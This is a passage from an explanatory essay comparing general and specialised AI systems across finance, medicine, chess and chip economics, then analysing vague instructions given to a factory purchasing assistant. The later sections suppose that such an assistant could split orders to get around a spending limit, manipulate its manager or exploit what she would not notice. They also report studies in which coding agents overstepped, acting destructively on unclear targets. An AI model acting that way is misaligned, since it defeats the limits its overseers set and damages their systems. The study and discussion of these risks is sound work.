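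GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, scored highest among the models, at 48.34%. Its lead may be partly an artefact, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to write the errors. Human experts scored 63.63%.

Training on the exact job was more useful than training on finance in general. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on error detection, its score rose by 10.70 points. A finance model that has practised summarising reports and answering questions hasn't necessarily learned to notice that a growth figure on page 2 contradicts a table on page 40. Some developers have had better results from training on a whole field. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter finance model beat general reasoning models on every financial benchmark its developers tried, while staying competitive in general reasoning. These are the developers' own results, and the model remained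 a general one with extra financial skill.

In medicine, specialising often helps a given model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and compared them by win rate, a weighted average of how often each model beat the others. Google's MedGemma models are medical versions of its general Gemma models. On tasks with checkable answers, the MedGemma model with 4 billion parameters had a win rate of 0.378, compared with 0.321 for its general counterpart, and the one with 27 billion had a win rate of 0.502, compared with 0.461.

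The gains are less reliable elsewhere. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that the smaller MedGemma beat its general counterpart in most medical specialties, but the larger MedGemma had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical articles, found that medical and general models mostly scored about the same, and the only statistically significant difference favoured the general model.

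Fine-tuning can even impair the skill it is supposed to improve. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version. An examination of the networks' internal components suggested that fine-tuning had made the model rely too heavily on certain components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising its knowledge, and that the model had become overconfident about specialist words.

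Large general models usually lead the overall rankings. In Warner and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks and GPT-5.2 came first on the open-ended ones, although a Chinese medical model, Baichuan M3, came third on the open-ended tasks. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and also found general models consistently ahead, but noted that the medical models did well for their size.

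The table compares some of these results. The last column shows a general model that did better than the specialised one in the same researchers' tests.

| Test | General starting model | After specialising | Stronger general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating (*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*) | o1: 1673 | o1-ioi: 2214 | o3: 2724 |
| 2025 olympiad, one attempt (Ficek and colleagues) | Small Nemotron: 21.7% | 48.5% | GLM-5.2: 66.0% |
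| The same | Large Nemotron: 45.5% | 50.7% | GLM-5.2: 66.0% |
| Errors in financial documents, F1 (He and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B: 9.85% | Dianjin-R1: 15.81% | Qwen3-8B: 39.99% |
| Checkable medical tasks, win rate (Warner and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B: 0.461 | MedGemma 27B: 0.502 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 0.663 |

The rows leave out the cases in which specialising made a model worse, such as Fin-R1. They still show why a buyer can reasonably prefer the general product even though specialising works. A fine-tuned model gets most of its ability from the model it started from, and a better starting model may appear within a year. The specialised model's owner then has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model or fall behind. Warner and colleagues expect that adapting the best general models to medicine would improve results further. This seems plausible, but few outsiders can retrain a company's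 best model.

The last column doesn't show that breadth caused the better scores. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation, scale of training and overall capability. The same objection applies to every row of the table. Unlike the small-scale parity experiment, none of these studies trained two equally large models with the same computing power, one on broad data and the other on narrow data.

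Specialised models also outperform general ones on some tasks. *MEDSYN* (2026) found that medical models averaged 64.10% diagnostic accuracy in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60.00% for proprietary general models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on MedGemma, reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. In that comparison, the general model that used the most computation needed 500 times as much as the smallest MedGemma.

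The kind of task also seems to matter. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and it beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. It was weaker at writing management plans and answering sequences of related questions. Classifying a disorder is a fixed task with a known set of answers, whereas a management plan may have to account for a patient's other illnesses, work and family. This fits Chollet's distinction between fixed tasks and jobs with unforeseen cases.

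### A dispute over medical products

Comparing finished products involves commercial interests as well as technical difficulties. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital group NYU Langone, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialised products that many doctors use. The general models did better on a set of 500 benchmark questions and on another 100 based on real queries from physicians.

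The benchmark result is open to doubt because the questions and answers may have been in the general models' training data. After reviewers raised this problem, the researchers added the 100 physicians' questions and had three doctors judge each response without knowing which system had produced it. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed found this part the most convincing. But one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the doctors' rankings would favour general models because those models write more fluently.

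OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann denied. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Neither study measured whether patients did better. Adam Rodman, the other outside expert, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model.

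### What the "bitter lesson" covers

People who expect general systems to win often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually do better. The two methods he had in mind were search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning from data or experience. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

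OpenAI's programming results fit Sutton's argument well. Engineers designed a selection procedure for o1-ioi, but o3, after more reinforcement learning, did better without it and had learned some of the same techniques. NVIDIA's results show that hand-designed procedures can still help a lot. On the 2025 olympiad, its five rounds of submission and correction raised the large model's score from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0. This need not contradict Sutton's argument, since those rounds are largely a way to spend more computation on search.

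But Sutton was writing about general methods, which can produce very narrow systems. Deep Blue relied on massive search and AlphaGo on search combined with learning, yet each played only one game. A network that learns to predict ad clicks from billions of past clicks follows Sutton's advice as closely as a chatbot does. His argument supports letting the factory's model learn when to reorder bearings instead of having engineers write the rules, but it gives no direct reason for the same model to know contract law.

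There may be an indirect reason for broad training, because some jobs don't produce enough data for learning at scale. A Go program can generate its own data by playing against itself millions of times. The factory can't place millions of orders to find out which ones go wrong. It could simulate its stockroom, but the simulation would contain only the kinds of trouble its programmers had thought of. A model that learns purchasing will therefore have to draw much of its knowledge from text about other things. An advertising company that records billions of clicks a day doesn't have this shortage of data.

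## When does a specialised system remain the better choice?

An advertising company can justify a narrow system for predicting clicks on cost and data alone. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue much more broadly that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Because every developer has limited resources, they expect specialised systems to generally beat general ones at their own jobs, even as AI improves.

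### Limited resources and conflicting tasks

A network has a fixed number of weights, and its developer has a fixed training budget. Goldfeder and colleagues reason that a network trained on a few tasks will therefore do better at them than one trained on many tasks with the same budget. As the number of tasks grew without limit, each task's share would approach zero.

However, no developer has to train for infinitely many tasks, and the training budget isn't always divided between tasks. When transfer occurs, as in the parity experiment, training on one task also helps with another.

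Tasks can also interfere with each other, which is one cause of negative transfer. Each training example pushes the network's weights in the direction that would improve the answer to that example. Suppose half of an assistant's training examples reward a bare part number and the other half reward a friendly explanation. The two halves may push some of the same weights in opposite directions and leave the network mediocre at both. Tasks may also compete for the network's limited capacity to store what it learns.

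Some developers build networks that use different subsets of their weights for different inputs. Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an acknowledgement that general systems work best when they specialise internally. That may be right, but it weakens the case against general products. The buyer still gets one model that does many jobs, and loses little if this design prevents most of the interference between them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system for both proteins and laundry could match a protein specialist if it had, for example, a separate submodel for proteins.

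AlphaFold is the paper's model case. DeepMind designed and trained the network for one scientific task and achieved a large gain in accuracy. The task suits a specialised system well because its form never changes and biologists can compare predictions with structures they have measured in the laboratory. AlphaFold shows how much a developer can achieve by concentrating on one task, but it doesn't show that broader training would have made the system worse. Testing that would require a comparable system trained on other things as well as proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues call it "plausible" that such a system would perform worse, but they report no experiment.

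### The no-free-lunch theorem

The paper also relies on a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. If one method does better on some problems, it must do worse on the rest, and this holds even if the other method chooses at random. In symbols,

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

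where *f* runs over every possible problem, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two methods, and *d* is any record of results after *m* different tries.

A small example shows why. Suppose the factory wants a low price and has time to check two of three suppliers, each of which charges either a low or a high price. There are eight possible combinations of prices. A program that checks the first two suppliers finds a low price in six of them, failing only when both prices are high. A program that checks the last two also succeeds in six, as does one that uses the first price to decide which supplier to check next. Using the first price doesn't help because, when all eight combinations count equally, one supplier's price gives no information about another's.

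Suppose the first two suppliers buy from the same wholesaler and always charge the same price. Only four price lists remain. Asking those two finds a low price in two of the four, while asking the first and third finds one in three of the four. The program that asks the first and third does better only because it suits the way these suppliers set their prices. Wolpert and Macready make the general point that a method's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on.

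A related theorem about learning from examples shows that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right, the same as guessing. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this average consists almost entirely of problems that don't arise in practice. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly no such program can produce the results of a million coin tosses. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The average is therefore taken mostly over noise, from which no method could learn anything. Real data compress well, so even unrelated subjects have some structure in common.

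Goldblum and his colleagues tested whether ordinary networks can use that shared structure. They trained networks designed for images on tables about ad clicks and airline delays, rearranged as pictures. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their errors on new data. Language models also favoured simple sequences over complicated ones, even before training, with random weights.

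This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem rules out general learning methods. Like Sutton's "bitter lesson", it supports general methods, not necessarily one trained model for every field. But the theorem gives Goldfeder and his colleagues little support either, because over all possible problems a specialised method does no better than a general one. Only experiments can settle whether the problems people actually have are different enough to need different systems.

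### Knowing about proteins and focusing on them

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's "bitter lesson" but still see a benefit in specialisation. They distinguish domain knowledge, which engineers build into a system, from domain focus, which means training and testing the system on one task. They expect that developers will need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein structure as computing power grows, but they think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. OpenAI's results with o1-ioi and o3 in programming contests fit the expectation that developers will need less domain knowledge.

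Chess provides some evidence for the second half. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of Llama, Meta's general-purpose language model, that was trained to play chess. The researchers estimated its rating at 2630 from games against the chess engine Stockfish at various strengths. That rating is higher than those of about 90% of human grandmasters. They cite an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general language model. The two models differ in more than their training data, so specialisation may not explain the whole gap, but the result shows that a system with a language model's design can play chess very well.

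Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to build adaptable systems rather than a collection of fixed single-purpose programs. Their proposed goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect it to start with generic knowledge from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the structure of unlabelled data, as language models do when they predict the next token. Their ideal specialist therefore trains broadly first and narrows afterwards. For the factory, the nearest existing equivalent would be a general model fine-tuned on purchasing.

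### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

LeCun had made a similar argument on a podcast in December 2025, saying that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. He used chess as one example. Searching through many possible moves takes more memory than people have, so even the best human players are bad at chess by a computer's standards.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, Hassabis described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning that with enough time, memory and data they could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He was also more impressed that people had invented chess than troubled that they play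 it imperfectly. The 2026 paper answers that people's time, memory and attention are always limited, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The exchange does very little to help a designer choose between a general system and a specialised one. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. LeCun and his co-authors grant that people can learn an incredible range of things. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call that range "general". Fortune (2026) reported from Davos a month later that both men doubted language models would lead to human-level intelligence. To find out whether a general model or a dedicated one would order parts more reliably for the same money, the factory would have to compare them on that job.

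### Chess engines and language models

Chess makes the comparison easy because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* pits language models against each other and against chess programs. Its ratings for November 15, 2026 included these:

| Player | Rating | Games | Average cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, a chess engine | 2357 (fixed) | 64 | not listed |
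| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 13 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high effort | 2178 | 18 | $3.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 61 | at least $1.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 118 | $0.04 |

The engine, Eubos, is still ahead, and the gap may be larger than the ratings indicate. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 114 points lower should score about a third of the available points, but Eubos had won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. Either most of its opponents were rated far below it, or the ranking overrates the best language models. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games, so its rating could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449.

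Eubos is also far from the strongest engine. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the best move in 100 new positions, using Stockfish's choice as the correct answer. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best general model scored below 40%. The best two of five human players, rated 2035 and 2400, each scored 75% on a sample of 20 puzzles. Because Stockfish supplies the answers, the test can't compare it with the models or the players, but Epoch's decision to use it shows how much people trust it.

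Engines are also much cheaper to run. An engine that runs for half an hour on a 50-watt laptop uses 0.025 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gemini 4 Carbon's average game costs more than 40 times as much. Engines calculate much faster, too. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second, whereas a language model relies on pattern recognition to pick out a few promising moves. Epoch allows a model up to a million tokens of output for a single puzzle.

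General models have improved very quickly at chess, although few people buy them to play it. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model tested against an engine, a version of o3, reached a rating of only about 758. On a separate Lichess-based scale, which isn't directly comparable, GPT-4 from 2023 is rated 6, below a program that moves at random, while o3 is rated 1334 and several models from 2026 are above 2000.

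The improvement has not been steady. GPT-5.4 is rated 1148 at high effort, but GPT-5.5, released a month later, is rated only 378 at the same setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is still ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that improves a general model for its main customers may make it worse at something few of them use. The developers of a chess engine would notice such a loss immediately.

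A chess teacher may still want both a chess engine and a language model. The engine can find the losing move, and the language model can explain the mistake to a ten-year-old. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, in which engineers combine strong specialists and design the connections between them. A general model can be one of the parts.

### How long a specialist stays ahead

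A specialised system that performs better today may not keep its lead long enough to repay its cost. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) studied this problem in computer chips in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom went to Intel for calculator chips. Intel designed a universal processor that software could adapt to the job, rather than a chip that could only run a calculator. Sales of such processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers, and the cycle continued for decades.

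A specialised chip can be much faster at its own task because its designers can arrange the memory and the flow of data for one kind of calculation. For a long time, that speed rarely justified the expense, because a company could spend millions of dollars on a specialised chip and find that ordinary processors had overtaken it a few years later. But the yearly improvement in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 2000–2004 to less than 10% after 2008. Specialised chips then kept their advantage for longer, and more companies switched to them, including those training neural networks.

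The effect of the slowdown is easy to calculate. If a specialised chip gives *A* times the performance per dollar and general chips improve by a fraction *r* each year, they catch up after

ln *A* / ln(1 + *r*)

years, assuming nobody updates the specialised chip. A tenfold advantage lasts about six years at 48% a year but about 24 years at 10%. A twofold advantage lasts less than two years at the faster rate and about seven at the slower one.

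Electric motors became specialised, whereas computers became more universal. In 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several hand-operated appliances. If powerful motors had quickly become cheap, one design might have served every appliance. They didn't, and today a blender's motor can be 350 times as powerful as the one in a hand-held fan. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that the rate of improvement was the main reason motors and computers diverged.

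By the same reasoning, a specialised AI system pays off only if its owner recovers the cost before general systems overtake it. Suppose a dedicated model costs $2 million and saves $1 million in its first year, compared with renting a general one. If the saving stays the same, the model pays for itself in two years. If the saving falls by 20% a year as general models improve, it takes about two years and four months. If the saving halves every year, the total approaches $2 million but never reaches it. If a new general model is both better and cheaper, the saving ends and the owner loses whatever cost is still unrecovered.

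With general models improving as fast as they did in 2025 and 2026, the rule favours projects that pay back within months. It would favour specialisation more if progress slowed. Thompson and Spanuth expected a similar shift towards specialised chips to reinforce itself, because every customer who switches takes away money that would have improved general chips. They also warned that users whose tasks are too small or unsuitable for a specialised chip would be left with general processors that hardly improve. Small customers of general AI models could face the same problem if the largest buyers built their own systems.

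The rule allows for the owner of a specialised system to retrain it with newer methods, and some of the progress in general AI will make that cheaper. But each retraining is a new investment that has to recover its own cost. Specialised and general systems can also support each other. For example, specialised chips made it cheaper to train the neural networks on which general models depend.

### Conditions that favour a specialised system

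High volume is the most obvious condition, since in the cost model a general system's small extra charge per use can eventually exceed the price of a dedicated system. The task must also stay stable long enough for the developer to recover that price. The rules of chess rarely change, but a purchasing assistant has to handle new suppliers, customs rules and product lines. A narrow system can still suit a changing task if retraining is routine, as it is for predicting ad clicks.

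A measurable goal helps because training works by improving a score. A chess engine can be scored on whether it wins, and a predicted protein structure on how close it is to the measured one. A clear score also makes the finished system easier to test. A goal like "keep our suppliers happy" is much harder to score, and a system trained on a poor substitute, such as the number of friendly emails sent, could learn to send more emails without making suppliers any happier.

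A specialised system may stay ahead of general models, even as they improve quickly, if its task depends on unusual data. TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI* describes a camera system that monitors the sizes of rocks on a quarry's conveyor belts and found hidden downtime amounting to 5–10% of operating hours. Another system maps peatland erosion from aerial images and depth data. The article argues that large AI companies have little data for such tasks and little reason to collect it, since few customers would pay. Its author runs a company that builds specialised systems, and the article does not compare either system's accuracy or cost with a general model's. The author also expects the big providers to turn to specialised fields as general AI becomes a commodity, which would shorten the time in which such projects can be profitable.

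The factory's ordering assistant meets few of these conditions. It places forty orders a day, its work keeps changing, and much of its data consists of ordinary emails. But a small narrow model would be the better choice for predicting when a bearing is about to fail. Suppose the factory fits a hundred vibration sensors that each take one reading a second. They would produce 8.64 million readings a day, and sending them all to a general model at a cent each would cost $86,400 a day. The machines also stay the same for years, the mechanics can check whether a bearing was worn, and no website describes how this factory's machines vibrate. When the narrow model predicts a failure, ordinary software can pass the part number to the general assistant, which writes to the supplier.

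## What must a system be able to do to follow a vague instruction?

Suppose the manager gives the factory's general assistant two instructions in October: "order 200 bearings when stock falls below 50" and "keep the line running this winter".

### Two orders to the parts assistant

The first order is exact, so an ordinary program could carry it out. Somebody has already done the harder part, which was to forecast demand and choose the number 50. Suppose the line uses ten bearings a week and deliveries take three weeks, so the factory uses about 30 bearings while it waits. If that figure typically varies by about 8 (its standard deviation), a stock of 50 will run out before the delivery arrives in fewer than one case in a hundred. In a bad winter, deliveries might take six weeks. The factory would then use about 60 bearings while it waited, and the stock would run out about four times in five.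 The program would still reorder at 50, because it has no way to make a new forecast.

The second order leaves the assistant to make the forecast and do much else, starting with inferring the goal. Taken literally, the order forbids stopping the line even for repairs or holidays. The manager presumably wants to supply her customers on time at a reasonable cost. To work that out, the assistant needs a model of what people in her position want. With such a model, it could also predict which reasons would persuade her to approve a purchase, whether or not they were the real reasons for it.

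The manager has not mentioned any limits either. The factory has authorised a monthly budget and a list of suppliers, but she would also object if the assistant bought uncertified electrical parts or asked the fitters to work through their rest days. To respect these unstated limits, the assistant needs to know something about product law, employment rules and how people expect colleagues to treat them. That knowledge also makes it easier for the assistant to find ways around the limits.

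Then the assistant has to predict what could stop the line, such as snow closing a road, a supplier going bankrupt, or rubber seals cracking sooner in a cold hall. This takes general knowledge of causes and effects, which would be just as useful for speculating on the price of bearings.

Choosing the means takes planning. The assistant could build up stock, find a second supplier, borrow parts from a sister factory or suggest that the mechanics service the machines early. It has to break each option into steps, compare the results and change the plan when a step fails. If the ordering system rejects a purchase for exceeding the spending limit, a good planner may notice that three smaller orders would go through.

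The assistant must also decide when to ask a question. It has to notice that it lacks a fact and judge whether a wrong guess would be worse than interrupting a busy person. An assistant that can judge what the manager would want to hear about can also judge what she is unlikely to notice.

Finally, the system has to determine when the job is done. The first order is complete once the supplier confirms the purchase, but no single event completes the winter order. The assistant has to keep checking the stock for months and at some point conclude that it is large enough. Bostrom's paperclip machine fails at this because it can never be certain that it has finished. A system that can manage a task for months without a new request could manage other long projects too.

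### Why the manager cannot write everything down

The manager could try to avoid all this by writing a longer order. Economists have long studied a similar problem between a principal, who wants some work done, and an agent, who does it. The ideal solution is a complete contingent contract, which would state what the agent must do in every situation that could arise. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes such a contract as the ideal for AI alignment too, where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

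This is hopeless for all but the simplest work because there are too many situations. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the winter, such as whether the main supplier is open and whether the road is clear, combine into 1,048,576 situations. Thirty combine into more than a billion. Many of these call for the same action, so a few general rules would cover most of them. But to write the rules, the manager has to know which facts she can ignore, and she cannot include a fact she hasn't thought of.

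Even a foreseeable case may not be worth writing down. Suppose writing a rule for a dock strike takes an hour, worth €60. If a strike has a 1% chance of happening and the wrong response would cost €3,000, the rule saves only €30 on average, so a sensible manager leaves it out. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) compares alignment to a principal-agent problem with costs of "explaining what we want". He also asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that covered more contingencies than any human could understand.

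Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests this may be unavoidable. A developer faces the same difficulty when specifying a reward, the score that training teaches a system to increase. People manage with incomplete contracts because law, custom and other structures outside the contract help to settle what the words leave open. A purchasing clerk who hears "keep the line running" won't bribe a supplier, even if nobody has told her not to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into AI that can replicate how people connect a contract with these outside structures. Such a system would have to understand much more than the work described in the contract.

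The cost per user of writing a rule falls when many users share it. If a thousand factories use the same rule for dock strikes, each pays six cents instead of €60. This is why standard inventory software is worth writing in great detail. The economics of contracts therefore explains vague instructions best where the work is unusual or changes quickly.

Sharing a general model also spreads costs, but it can spread the same mistake to every user. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, says that AI systems' mistakes in buying things for people do not distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if a thousand factories rent one model and give it the same winter order, it may fill in what the order leaves out in the same way for all of them. They could all double their stock of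 bearings in November and cause the shortage they were trying to avoid.

### The argument and its premises

These points make up an argument that following vague instructions makes a system more capable than its designer intended. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To be useful for work in general, a system must accept open-ended requests.
2. An open-ended request does not settle what the system should do.
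3. Filling the gap well takes knowledge of the world, a model of what people want, and planning.
4. Those abilities are not tied to the function for which somebody supplied the system.
5. Therefore, the system can do more than its designer intended.

The first premise is plausible for work in general, but the factory only needs help with purchasing. A human planner could turn the winter order into exact targets, such as at most a 1% chance of running out of any part and at most €80,000 of extra stock. Ordinary inventory software could then calculate when to reorder each part, without ever receiving a vague instruction. But planners cost money and have to redo their work when conditions change, and developers are trying to remove that cost. Hadfield and Koh illustrate the general instructions that developers want agents to carry out by quoting a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of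 DeepMind, for an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The first premise is therefore best read as a description of commercial pressure rather than a logical necessity.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, and people do leave a lot out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first and final wordings of 203 questions that three junior researchers had put to AI research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. In 176 cases, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. The most common omission was scope, such as a period or place. Because the study selected conversations in which a researcher had reworded the question, it overstates how often people leave information out. Many omissions are also harmless. If the manager doesn't name a courier, the assistant can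 usually pick any.

The third premise holds for a system that deals well with gaps nobody foresaw. When the designer has foreseen the gaps, an online form can ask for a budget, a deadline and a list of critical machines without any model of what people want. But suppose a manufacturer replaces a seal with two near-equivalents, one of which is unsuitable for food machinery. No box on the form covers this, so the system has to recognise for itself that there is something to ask about. A program could also stop whenever it met an unfamiliar case, but in a job full of such cases it would hand most of the work back to the clerk.

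The fourth premise is the weakest, because some abilities carry over to other tasks more than others. Knowing which roads close in January is of little use outside logistics, and a system can know it without knowing any virology. Today's assistants know about both because developers train them on a vast range of text, not because vague instructions require it. Planning and modelling people seem harder to confine to one field. The steps an assistant takes to find a second supplier when the first one fails look much like those it would take to get around a spending limit. How much they have in common depends on whether large models learn separate skills or one general method, which Michaud and colleagues left open.

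The assistant needs a model of the manager's wishes to do its job, so that model isn't an unintended capability. The unintended capability is something that comes with it, such as skill at manipulating her. The conclusion also concerns only what the system can do. An assistant that could write a manipulative letter may never do so, and it can't send one by email unless it has an account.

If a system fills unforeseen gaps in its instructions well without help, and the abilities it needs to do this are also useful outside the job, then the system can do things the job does not require. We can't infer from this how many such things there are or how dangerous they might be, because that depends on how the developer trained the system and what the factory has connected it to.

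### How often agents guess, ask or overreach

An assistant may have the abilities needed to fill a gap in an instruction and still use them badly. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using agents that maintain software and servers. These agents are language models connected to tools that let them act, for example by running commands or changing files. They were tested on 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old copies of code or restarting a service, each modelled on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

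The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, 2,208 in all. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The simulated computer system and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour had to come from the wording. A program compared the system before and after each run, and counted the run as overstepping if the agent changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than the job required. The agents could act without asking for approval.

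The table shows results for five combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Most of the remaining runs ended without a clear action or question, for example with only a plan.

| Agent software and model | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
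| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

All five overstepped more often than they acted correctly. Among the runs in which an agent did act, it overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8%. (The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, which is a mistake.)

Unclear targets reduced accuracy the most. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of actions were correct, compared with only 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. A low score is unavoidable in the second case, because even a perfect reader could only guess. The rate at which agents acted anyway is more revealing, and it ranged from 36.4% of runs for Claude Code to 81.3% for DeepSeek-v4.

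The possible damage also made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected shared or live systems. A careful clerk, by contrast, would guess which box of screws to order but check before cancelling a supplier's contract.

Whether an agent asks for clarification depends partly on the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex program as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option.

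These rates do not predict how often accidents happen in real companies, where people approve some actions and agents can use more background information. None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026, and a stronger one might do better. The study also counts only one action per job as correct, although another may sometimes be defensible.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models and measured how much asking for missing information helps. The researchers took tasks that agents could complete and deleted one or two pieces of information, which could be the goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or the context needed to understand the request. The winter order arguably lacks all four, since it doesn't define success, set a budget, name a forecast or specify which line. The researchers tested the agents with and without a simulated user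 who could supply what was missing.

When given full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed each of 100 tasks involving various software tools at least once in three attempts. It succeeded on 47% when information was missing and on 78% when it could ask for that information. The perfect score with full instructions results from how the tasks were selected, and half of the altered versions were ones on which agents had failed in earlier trials. The figures therefore show how much of the lost performance asking can recover, but not how often ordinary requests go wrong.

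The results are also relevant to the third premise. When context was missing, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 91.7% of tasks without help. When a constraint was missing, it succeeded on 36.7%, which rose to 77.5% when it could ask. The first figure is rough, since the percentages imply only about a dozen tasks with missing context. But the contrast makes sense, because a model that has read widely can often work out what jargon means, but it can't learn from that reading that this manager has €80,000 to spend.

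Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The prompt also affected how often a model asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, but 124 when it described a busy executive, and its results were worse with the executive prompt.

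An agent that tells the user about its guess doesn't necessarily do better work. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, research agents that stated their assumptions and carried on lost more quality than agents that noticed no gap. This is probably because agents notice only the more serious gaps. Incomplete questions didn't make the reports' citations noticeably less accurate, so a reader could check every source and still not realise that the report answers a slightly different question.

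### Does better understanding lower the risk?

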